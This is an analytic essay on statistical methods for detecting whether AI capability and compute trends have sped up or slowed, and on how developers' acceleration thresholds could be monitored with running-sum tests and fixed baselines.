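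A smaller speed-up is harder to rule out. If the slope had increased by 40%, the increase METR found for all developers together, the trend would have reached about 170. Astra, at 165, lies between that and the unchanged trend.

The public frontier could also stay steady for months while one developer doubles its pace. Suppose the leading company is at 150 and gains 15 points a year, while a competitor is at 145 and speeds up from 13 points a year to 26. The competitor needs five and a half months to catch up, and until then its speedup doesn't affect the record scores. If it holds back models from release, the delay is longer. METR's result is therefore compatible with a steady public frontier so far. But if Anthropic has doubled its pace and takes the lead with the models it releases, the public trend should eventually become steeper too.

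Combining data from several companies can also create a speed-up that no single company has had. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and growth in the total sped up as Anthropic's share increased.

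The record of 174 reported for November 2026 on the public index would be about 6 points above the trend if later editions of the index confirm it, around the upper end of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval. It would also almost exactly match a slope 40% steeper since October 2025. However, Astra was 3 points below that steeper line only two months earlier, so a jump would explain the two scores at least as well. Adding the new record to the fit would raise the slope by only about 1 point a year, because the other records still determine most of it. The next few records would show whether the trend had moved up or become steeper.

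TasteVal, an evaluation from October 2026, shows a much larger change. Its analysis puts a break in December 2025, when the doubling time fell from 14.0 months to 3.0 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). In doublings per year, the slope rose from 0.9 to 4.0 (95% interval 2.4 to 7.1). Even the lower end of that interval is nearly three times the old slope. Much of the contrast comes from the slow rate before the break, since METR's time horizons were already doubling every four to seven months.

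The interval for a new doubling time also depends on whether the analyst fixes the date of the break. At 4 doublings a year, the measure would gain 3.3 doublings in the ten months from December to October. If the break came two months later, nearly all of that gain would have happened in eight months, and the doubling time would be 2.5 months. If it came two months earlier, the doubling time would be about 3.5 months. Re-estimating the break date in each resampled data set includes this uncertainty, so it gives a wider interval than fixing the break at December.

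Evidence from everyday work gives less support for a speed-up. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. He cites OpenAI's internal data from June to October 2026, in which the length of real research tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

Four months is too short to establish either a slower or a faster pace. With eight models a year and a scatter of half a doubling, two slopes would have to differ by about 9 doublings a year for a test to have 80% power. If the starting pace were 3 doublings a year, even a complete halt would be too small a change to detect. Data from many real tasks may have less scatter, which would make the test more sensitive, but OpenAI's figures come from a single company.

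## Has a slowdown been detected in capabilities or in training compute?

Later results have not confirmed any of the main claims made since 2025 that AI capabilities are improving more slowly. Most of those claims rested on too few models to reliably detect even a complete halt. The data show one plateau, in the base models that OpenAI built its products on between 2023 and 2025, but capabilities kept rising in those years. Outsiders can't tell whether growth in training compute has slowed, because the leading developers no longer publish the figures.

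### A sigmoid through 15 time horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made the most detailed case for a slowdown. They took METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted an S-shaped curve to them:

$$h=\gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d+\delta_2)$$

Here $h$ is the horizon, $d$ the release date and $\gamma$ the ceiling. The curve bends at its inflection point, where the horizon is half the ceiling. Kwa and colleagues had argued that a sigmoid fitted to their data would reach its inflection point only far in the future. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

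On a logarithmic scale, the slope of a sigmoid is proportional to $1-\sigma$, so at the inflection point it is half its early value. The claim therefore implied that the pace, in doublings per year, had already halved and that the horizon could at most double again.

To explain the bend, Ge and colleagues split capability into two components:

$$h=\gamma_1\,h_{\text{base}}\,(1+\gamma_2\,h_{\text{reasoning}})$$

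The base component covers the underlying language model, and the reasoning component is zero for models that don't reason. Each follows its own sigmoid. The fit places the base component's inflection point at 21 November 2024 and projects the reasoning component's for 6 June 2026. On this view, reasoning became the main source of progress just as improvement in base models was slowing, and the exponential trend will end unless another breakthrough replaces reasoning in that role. Ge and colleagues offer this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and say they are not attempting a rigorous forecast.

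They also prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first and flattens after the last inflection point. On a logarithmic scale, such a product can only slow down, because each factor's growth rate falls as it nears its ceiling, so it could not have produced the speed-up of 2024. The fitted model can produce that speed-up because the 1 in the brackets lets reasoning's contribution start near zero. The theorem therefore gives the fitted model little support.

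The table shows how closely each curve fits the 15 horizons. The last column is the square root of the reported error, in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 |
| Two components, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two components, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 |
| Two components, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

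The last row shows that these errors don't fairly compare the curves' shapes. With the reasoning component set to zero, the last curve's two exponentials reduce to one, so it can take any shape METR's curve can. Its error is three times as large only because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success on individual tasks instead of to the horizons. They acknowledge that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair, that their models have more parameters, and that they tested every curve on the data they fitted it to.

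The older models also barely affect the fit when errors are measured in minutes. A sigmoid with the same inflection date and about the same error levels off at roughly three and a half hours. Extended back in time, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, whereas METR measured about 5 minutes. It gives GPT-2 a quarter of a millisecond instead of 2 seconds, an error of 13 doublings that is negligible in minutes.

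The bend therefore depends on the newest models, and only three of the 15 came out after it: Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. With a scatter of half a doubling, the slope of a line through those three has a standard error of 1.9 doublings a year, or 1.0 if the line must join the old trend. Even with the smaller error, the smallest slowdown detectable with 80% power is 2.8 doublings a year, which is nearly a complete halt for a horizon that doubles every four months, or three times a year. The power to detect a halving of the growth rate was about 30%.

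### Why the ceiling is so uncertain

Early on, a sigmoid is almost identical to an exponential curve. If $E$ is that exponential, the sigmoid is

$$h=E\left(1-\frac{h}{\gamma}\right)$$

so a horizon at 10% of its ceiling is 10% below the exponential.

| Horizon as a share of its ceiling | Doublings below the exponential | Slope relative to its early value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 90% |
| 25% | 0.4 | 75% |
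| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 75% | 2 | 25% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 10% |

Models typically lie half a doubling from the trend, and a ceiling doesn't cause a shortfall that large until the horizon passes a quarter of the ceiling. An analyst whose best model has a horizon of 3 hours therefore can't tell a ceiling of 30 hours from one of 3,000 hours, or from no ceiling. But a few weak results at the end of the series can pull the fitted ceiling down to just above the latest model's horizon.

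Something like this seems to have happened here. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the last model in the data, had a horizon of nearly five hours, above the ceiling of three and a half hours. Even the lower end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is above that ceiling.

The two-component model's projection held only slightly longer. It stays close to METR's exponential until 3 July 2026 and then levels off, but measured time horizons had exceeded both curves before that date. An exponential fitted to the same 15 models reaches about five hours on 3 July. By then, METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (or 7 hours 38 minutes after its tentative correction for noisy human times) and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

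This is evidence against these particular curves, but not against a plateau in general. A sigmoid refitted today would have a later inflection point and a higher ceiling. An analyst who refits the curve after every record can always predict that a plateau is near, so the hypothesis is testable only if the analyst fixes the ceiling in advance.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the base models underneath

In 2025, many people took GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 as signs that larger models were no longer much better. *A Bear Case*, a forum post, argued that the measured gains from scaling are in text prediction, not in general intelligence or practical usefulness. It added that OpenAI itself seemed to expect little from more scaling, because the company apparently planned to use the name GPT-5 for a combination of its existing models rather than a hundredfold scale-up of GPT-4. It also predicted that reinforcement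 learning would not generalise much beyond tasks whose answers are easy to check.

Two releases were far too few to show whether capabilities in general had slowed. GPT-5 came out less than four months after o3. If progress had stopped on the day of o3's release, GPT-5's horizon would have been about 0.9 doublings below a trend that doubled every four months. An analyst who knew the trend exactly would still have found that shortfall significant less than half the time. If the pace had only halved, they would have found a significant shortfall about 15% of the time.

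Seven models set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index between GPT-5 and June 2026, with a scatter of about 1.2 points. These are now enough to detect a change of roughly 7 or 8 points a year, or about half the pace, by comparing their slope with that of the six records up to GPT-5. If the pace had halved after GPT-5, the record would have been near 156 in June 2026, but it was 162.5. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian press report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

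The pessimism continued for some months after GPT-5's release. In early 2026 the podcaster Rob Wiblin published an explanation of why people expected progress to take longer. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes that explanation as possibly "the worst-timed thing I've ever published".

The narrower claim, that base models had stopped improving, has better support. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of unseen text, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, but thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was an exception, about level with the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI could therefore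 already train a better base model in early 2025, but built its next products on weaker and presumably cheaper ones.

The plateau ended in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports a two-line fit to the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) bases the claim in its title on the same figures. The claim is right for 2026, but the earlier plateau is not visible in the first line. At 0.022 a year, the total fall up to the break is about 0.08, which is no more than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

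This speed-up needs the same caution as a slowdown, because the series is short and the break date was estimated from the same data. The ratio of seven is also sensitive to small errors in the old slope, which is close to zero. If the old slope were 0.011 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be 14, even though the difference between the slopes would barely change.

The plateau could be partly an artifact. thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so a better model could have the same log-perplexity as an older one. OpenAI also concedes that the test set is small.

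If the plateau is real, it resembles the flattening base component that Ge and colleagues proposed. Their sigmoid can't start rising steeply again once it flattens, though, and OpenAI's base models did so in 2026. A real plateau would also show that one input to progress can stall for years while benchmark scores keep rising.

### A return to the old pace after o3

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, forecast that the doubling time would go back to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending.

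A commenter thought this had already happened. On METR's plot of 80% horizons, the commenter saw stagnation after GPT-4, rapid growth up to o3, and then a return to the old slope at a higher level. Another replied that the 50% plot showed no such clear slowdown and preferred to wait for the next models.

That was sensible, because only about ten months had passed since o3. A change in doubling time from four months to seven takes about nine months to detect if the trend lines before and after it must meet, and about 15 months otherwise. Both figures apply only to a date fixed in advance, but the commenter had picked o3 because the plot seemed to bend there.

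The disagreement between the two plots may also come from METR's success curves, which are probably too shallow for the strongest models. This would make progress appear to slow down on the 80% plot and speed up on the 50% plot.

The next models improved faster than the slower trend predicted. METR's estimate of the 80% horizon for o3 was roughly 20 minutes. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would have reached a little over an hour by April 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was about three hours. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the 80% horizon kept doubling about every four months, though one model is not enough evidence to establish that pace.

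### OpenAI's own research tasks

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam used figures on how often OpenAI's agents complete real work tasks that its researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Naam put the 80% horizon at roughly 15 minutes for January to July 2026 and noted that July was similar to the average for the whole period.

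Naam's main point is that real research is much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest, since the benchmark trend implied an 80% horizon of about four hours. That is a difference in level, and if real tasks were always 16 times harder, the trend line would be four doublings lower but just as steep. Only the comparison of July with the average bears on the pace, and it is not very sensitive. The middle of the period is April, so July should be about three months ahead of the average. Over three months, the horizon would grow from 15 minutes to 25 with a doubling time of four months, or to 20 with a doubling time of seven. It is hard to tell 15 minutes from 20 in data that put all tasks under 15 minutes into one group.

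Two features of the data would also make growth look flatter than it was. Use of the agents grew very quickly during 2026, so if every session counts equally, the later months dominate the average and pull it towards July. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which Naam drew on, also reports that researchers increasingly delegated longer and more complex tasks. That would hold success rates down even as the agents improved. OpenAI summarised success rates as having "generally increased" from January to July across several levels of difficulty.

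In November, OpenAI published a second report with the same main title. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Running an S-curve through the two groups at each date gives a rough idea of the horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes | 5 months |
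| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures extrapolate a long way from the data, but they are close to what Naam found in November, when he put OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after adjusting for unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, and Google's at about nine. Naam may therefore be right that the 80% horizon was nearly flat, even though the agents were quickly getting better at long tasks, which they had usually failed. Their reliability on tasks they could mostly do already improved little.

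Neither row can show a slowdown, because OpenAI has published no comparable figures from before 2026 that would give an earlier slope. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so some of the improvement may not be real.

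### Training compute

OpenAI attributes the faster improvement of its base models in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. That suggests its training compute has not stalled, but OpenAI gave no figures. Outsiders have to estimate the compute of closed models from clues such as the number of chips, the length of training or the price of the model. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, and hardly any exist for the closed frontier models of 2026.

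In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier models was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, or 2.0 to 2.3 doublings. *METR Time Horizons* cites a lower historical figure of 3 to 4 times a year. The table shows how long it would take to detect a change from 4.5-fold annual growth, using the same calculation as for capabilities and assuming that estimates typically lie a factor of two from the trend. Each cell gives the wait if the new trend line must join the old one, then the wait if it can start anywhere.

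| Change in growth | 8 estimates a year | 4 estimates a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 4.5-fold a year to none | 10 to 16 months | 13 to 21 months |
| From 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year (half the slope) | 16 to 26 months | 21 to 33 months |

A factor of two is optimistic, because real differences between models add to the errors in the estimates. If the typical distance is a factor of four, all the waits are about 60% longer. A year of data might therefore not reveal a complete halt in compute growth, even with eight estimates. Waiting longer doesn't help if there are no estimates for the leading models.

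Following one company's flagship models is also misleading. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training, where it could make faster gains with less compute. This looks like a sharp reversal on a plot of OpenAI's main releases, while a plot of record-sized models leaves GPT-5 out. Neither plot shows whether OpenAI had less compute to spend. The result also depends on whether the analyst counts reinforcement learning. If developers shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, a series covering only pretraining will slow down even if the total keeps growing.

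Gaps in compute data have misled analysts before. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero of 2017 and OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 used the same amount of compute to within a factor of about two. At the 3.4-month doubling time that Amodei and Hernandez had estimated, compute would have grown more than 500-fold between them. An analyst who looked only at the largest models could have concluded in 2020 that growth had nearly stopped. GPT-4 then used roughly 65 times as much compute as GPT-3, by Epoch AI's estimate, or a doubling every five or six months.

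*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) divides the history of training compute into periods, using data on 123 systems. Compute doubled roughly every 20 months in the six decades before 2010, a period that includes only 19 of the systems, and about every six months after that. The paper also identifies a separate trend of 16 very large models from late 2015, whose training compute started 10 to 100 times higher and doubled about every ten months.

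The change around 2010 is so large that finding it hardly depends on the exact date or the choice of models. The evidence for a third era is less secure. That era combines a level shift with a slower slope, and identifying it requires sorting models into large and ordinary ones by compute, the quantity whose trend is in question. An analyst can pick out the highest points in any scattered set and draw a separate line through them. Epoch AI's later estimate of 4- to 5-fold growth a year corresponds to a doubling time of five to six months, much closer to the trend for ordinary models than to the slower trend for large ones.

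Developers know their own training compute, so they can easily tell whether its growth has slowed. METR saw Anthropic's data and could rule out faster compute growth as the cause of the company's speed-up. If developers published one exact compute figure per model, the estimation error would disappear, leaving only the real differences between models.

### How to report that nothing changed

Much of the confusion over these claims comes from treating "no significant change" as a result in itself. A useful report gives the estimated change in slope, its interval, and the smallest change the data could have revealed. For example, in the comparison of index records before and after GPT-5, the difference between the two slopes has a standard error of about 2.6 points a year. Allowing for the small number of models, the minimum detectable change is about 8 points a year, and an estimated change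 of +1 would have a 95% interval from about −5 to +7. With that result, progress would be very unlikely to have stopped but could easily have slowed by a fifth.

Analysts should calculate the minimum detectable change from the release dates and the scatter in the data, not from the change they estimated. Some calculate a test's power afterwards by treating the estimated change as the true one. This adds nothing to the test result, because a result that just misses significance then always has a power of about 50%, and a smaller estimate has less.

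To claim that the pace is steady, an analyst can use an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The null hypothesis is now that the slope has changed by at least some margin $\delta$, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a slowdown of $\delta$ and one against a speed-up of $\delta$. Both succeed if the 90% interval for the change lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$:

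$$|\hat D|+c\cdot\text{SE}<\delta$$

Here $\hat D$ is the estimated change in slope, and $c$ is 1.64 in large samples and somewhat more in small ones. In the example, the 90% interval runs from about −4 to +6 points a year. The test succeeds with a margin of 7, half the index's pace, so the analyst can say that the pace has neither fallen nor risen by half or more. The test fails with a margin of 3 because the interval extends beyond ±3.

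The analyst has to choose the margin before looking at the data, because almost any result passes if the margin is wide enough. Drug regulators, for example, set theirs in advance and generally accept a generic medicine if the 90% confidence interval for its absorption relative to the original lies between 80% and 125%. AI progress has no agreed margin, but a halving or doubling of the pace would be a natural starting point.

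Ruling out a halving of the pace takes about as long as detecting one. If the true change is zero, an equivalence test has 80% power when its margin is about 2.9 standard errors, while an ordinary test has the same power when the true change is about 2.8 standard errors. For an index that rises 15 points a year, with eight models a year and a scatter of 2 points, ruling out a halving takes about 12 months if the analyst already knows the old slope. Six months after GPT-5, an analyst with such an index could not have shown whether progress had slowed by half.

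## How should a change be monitored while results are still arriving?

According to thezvi, the estimated speed-up at Anthropic rose from at least 1.5 times, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, to METR's 1.9 times within about six weeks in the autumn of 2026. Most people who follow AI progress update their estimates this way, refitting the trend whenever a model comes out, but an ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst looks at the data only once.

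### Testing after every release

Suppose the pace never changes and an analyst tests each new model against the old trend at the 5% level. With eight models a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^8=34\%$$

in the first year, and 56% over two years. Retesting the whole series after each release does somewhat better, because successive tests share most of their data. In the simplest case, where the analyst retests a running average after each new result, the false positive rate is 5% for one test, 14% for five, 19% for ten and 25% for twenty. It keeps rising, so an analyst who never stops testing will eventually report a change that never happened.

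Stopping at the first significant result also exaggerates the size of a real change. The test is most likely to reach significance just after a few models have scored unusually high or low by luck, and the estimated slope includes that luck.

### A running sum of shortfalls

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a better rule in 1954 for factories that inspect their products continuously. It is called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. To watch for a slowdown in AI progress, an analyst would apply it as follows:

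1. Fit the trend to past models, then freeze it. Let $s$ be the residual scatter.
2. When a new model comes out, calculate how far its score $y_i$ falls short of the trend's prediction $\hat y_i$, in units of the scatter: $z_i=(\hat y_i-y_i)/s$.
3. Subtract an allowance $k$ and add the rest to the running sum, which can't fall below zero: $S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+z_i-k)$.
4. Raise an alarm when $S_i$ exceeds a limit $h$.

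The allowance cancels small shortfalls, which are common when nothing has changed. Analysts usually set it to half the shift they want to detect, so $k$ is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. Because the sum can't go below zero, a run of good models doesn't offset the shortfalls from a later slowdown. A second sum, with the sign of $z_i$ reversed and the same allowance and limit, detects a speed-up.

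In the table, the invented index slows from 15 to 7.5 points a year just after its trend reaches 150. The scatter is 2 points, a model comes out every month and a half, and the limit is 4.

| New model | Trend predicts | Score | Shortfall, standard deviations | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151.9 | 152.9 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 153.8 | 150.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 155.6 | 153.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 157.5 | 153.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
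| 5 | 159.4 | 155.6 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

The rule raises the alarm at the fifth model, seven and a half months after the change. No single model is far enough below the trend to be significant at the 5% level. The last time the sum was at zero gives a rough date for the change. Here that date is just after the first model, which is one release too late.

Statisticians describe such rules by their average run length, the average number of results before an alarm. The values below for limits of 4 and 5 are standard textbook figures for an allowance of 0.5 with both sums running. The other values are calculated using the same assumptions.

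| Rule | Models before a false alarm | At 8 models a year | Models to detect a shift of one standard deviation | At 8 models a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test each model at 5% | 20 | 2.5 years | 5.9 | 9 months |
| Running sum, limit 3 | 59 | 7 years | 6.4 | 10 months |
| Running sum, limit 4 | 168 | 21 years | 8.4 | 13 months |
| Running sum, limit 5 | 465 | 58 years | 10.4 | 16 months |

A limit of 4 gives a false alarm in roughly 5% of years. An analyst could get the same false alarm rate by testing single models against a stricter threshold, but would then need 25 models, or about three years, to notice the shift.

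A change of slope is easier to detect than a fixed shift because the gap between new results and the old trend keeps growing. With a limit of 4, the running sum typically detects a halving of the pace at about the fifth model and a doubling at about the third, after four and a half months.

These figures hold only if the analyst knows the old trend exactly, which is far from true for AI. A trend fitted to 12 past models has a slope with a standard error of about 1.3 points a year. One year after the last of those models, an error of that size would put the trend line off by 2.3 points, more than one standard deviation. The rule would then raise a false alarm during steady progress, long before the 21 years are up. Errors that persist from one model to the next also make false alarms come sooner.

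### A limit that allows for an uncertain trend

The economists Chu, Stinchcombe and White dealt with this uncertainty in *Monitoring Structural Change* (1996). They start from $m$ past results from a period in which the trend was stable. In one of their tests, the analyst refits the line before each release, forecasts the next score, and divides the miss by the standard deviation of the forecast, which includes the uncertainty of the line. The analyst then adds up all these misses without an allowance or a reset. The alarm limit rises as results arrive, so that the chance of ever crossing it by luck stays at 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. One limit with this property, for a sum $Q_n$ after $n$ new results, is

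$$|Q_n|>\sqrt{(m+n)\left(6.0+\ln\frac{m+n}{m}\right)}$$

Their other test compares the refitted slope and level with the original ones, again using a limit that rises over time.

This protection makes detection slower. With 12 past models, if the pace halved, the sum would typically cross the limit at about the twelfth new model, a year and a half after the change. Some of the delay occurs because the refitted line gradually shifts towards the new data, so each new shortfall looks smaller. A change that comes after years of monitoring takes even longer to detect, because the limit has risen and the sum still contains old noise. Page's rule avoids this extra delay by resetting the sum to zero, but it is certain to give a false alarm eventually.

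### Thresholds that depend on the pace

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how the leading developers' safety policies define an acceleration in AI progress. OpenAI's threshold is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's policy refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate, defined as two years of progress at the baseline rate within one year.

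In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so together they produce ninefold growth. Doubling the pace of progress means 81-fold growth in a year, which is twice the slope on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling that input needn't double the pace.

A doubling alone isn't enough. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration. A break test can help with the measured pace, but it can't estimate how fast research would have gone without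 AI. (Anthropic can also reach the threshold with a model that could replace all its research staff at competitive cost.)

In May 2026, METR criticised the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which came partly from a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of questions, and noted from its own earlier research that people find it hard to give calibrated answers in such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

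By August, Anthropic was reporting acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of that report, according to Zinner, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. No benchmark series could distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2. Distinguishing even 1.7 from 2 would take about 17 months of results, with eight new models a year, if the old pace were 13.6 points a year and known exactly.

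On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Anthropic changed its position in a share-offering document filed the next day. It had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling.

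The determination came without the analysis Anthropic had promised five days earlier, which ETV Bharat reports will cover where the company stands relative to the policy. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination, and nothing in the filing about which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. Anthropic also redacted the forecasts METR saw, so outsiders can't test the basis for the determination.

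### A fixed baseline

Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that outsiders could check. They first fit a baseline slope $r_0$ to a fixed period, such as 2024. They then measure the pace between a developer's newest frontier model and an earlier one released at least three months before:

$$r=\frac{C_n-C_{n-k}}{t_n-t_{n-k}}$$

Here $C$ is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or a similar index, and $t$ is its release date. A developer crosses the threshold if $r$ is at least five times $r_0$. The factor of five comes from OpenAI's policy, if "several months" means three. Three months at five times the normal pace puts a developer 12 months ahead of the old trend, as does a year at twice the normal pace.

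They applied the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's index. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, so the pace between the two was 43.6 points a year. Their baseline, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two paces was 2.66, well under five.

A pace based on two models is very noisy. With a scatter of 2 points, the 95% interval for that ratio would run from about 1.7 to 3.6, even if the baseline were exact. Replacing the baseline with Anthropic's own 13.6 points a year would raise the ratio to 3.2. Reaching five times the baseline over three months requires a jump of about 20 points, so the rule still gives almost no false alarms, but it would also almost never detect a true doubling. The proposal is useful as a common minimum, but not as an early warning.

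Anterola and colleagues fix the baseline period because a moving baseline can hide a steady acceleration. Suppose the pace rises by a quarter every year, from 15 points a year to 18.8, 23.4 and 29.3. An analyst who compares each year with the one before always finds a ratio of 1.25, which is too small a change to detect in a single year of data. An analyst who compares each year with the first finds ratios of 1.25, 1.56 and 1.95. A moving baseline hides a gradual slowdown in the same way.

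A fixed baseline makes every later ratio too high if the chosen period was unusually slow, as Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been. Anthropic's comparison with its fastest extended period of progress without AI is a sensible safeguard if the company names the period and publishes the slope.

### Late alarms and false ones

No rule avoids both late alarms and false ones, so the choice of limit depends on what each would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the change is real, $L$ the cost of responding late to a real change and $F$ the cost of responding to a false alarm. Acting now has the lower expected cost if

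$$p>\frac{F}{F+L}$$

If a late response does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile once the probability that the rate has changed reaches 10%. A 5% significance level does not take these harms into account.

The best argument for acting early is that the evidence arrives late. The research behind a model is finished before anyone can score it, and reporting adds more delay. Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to 15 July. If the pace has doubled, each month of delay puts the field another month ahead of the old trend. Anthropic has disclosed that it once failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the company plans to have measures against theft and close monitoring of its AI development in place by the time it reaches its threshold.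 Detecting the crossing months later would be too late to meet that schedule.

The case for waiting rests on the harm a false alarm can do and on who can check the alarm. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that CEO Dario Amodei considers six weeks substantial when only a few months separate the leading US companies. If repeated false alarms cause such delays, a careful developer may lose its lead to a less careful one, and its staff may stop taking alarms seriously. And if a developer can use private forecasts to decide whether a threshold has been met, it can also use them to avoid declaring an alarm, and outsiders can't check its decision.

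These arguments apply to different kinds of response. Measures that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse need little evidence. One example is the 14-day wait that Anthropic will impose before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. (Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days.) A long halt in training needs stronger evidence. With running sums, a developer could begin the less disruptive measures when a sum passes 3 and wait until it passes 5 to begin the more disruptive ones. A looser rule, such as the one that gave Ho and colleagues a 38% false positive rate, is suitable only for deciding where to look more closely.

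A false report of a slowdown could also do harm by persuading a government or a developer to relax safeguards. Whoever sets the limits should use the same ones for slowdowns and accelerations. The potential harm from an error should determine how people respond to a reported change, not how much evidence is needed to report it.

### A monitoring plan

Suppose evaluators begin monitoring on 1 January 2027. Before that date, they publish the list of models in the baseline, the fitted trend, the scatter, the allowance and the limits. They also name the smallest change that matters, such as a halving or doubling of the pace, and calculate how long their rule would take to detect it. Readers then know when the absence of an alarm starts to count as evidence that no change that large has occurred. If the evaluators later revise the index, they recalculate the old and new scores together and keep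 the rule unchanged.

The evaluators then test every model of a kind they specified in advance, including those that set no record. If they tracked only records, a complete stall would add nothing to the sum. Small models need a separate baseline, because a single one could otherwise set off the alarm. Testing 16 comparable models a year instead of eight would shorten the typical wait to detect a halving of the rate of progress from seven and a half months to about six, but it would also halve the average time between false alarms.

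They also need tasks that no developer has seen and that the best models can't yet complete. Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated research had saturated by August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One solution is to write a large reserve of tasks at the start, including very hard ones, and split it at random into batches, so that the batches differ in difficulty only by chance. Each new model attempts a fresh batch several times, and a few older models attempt the same batch to reveal any shift in difficulty.

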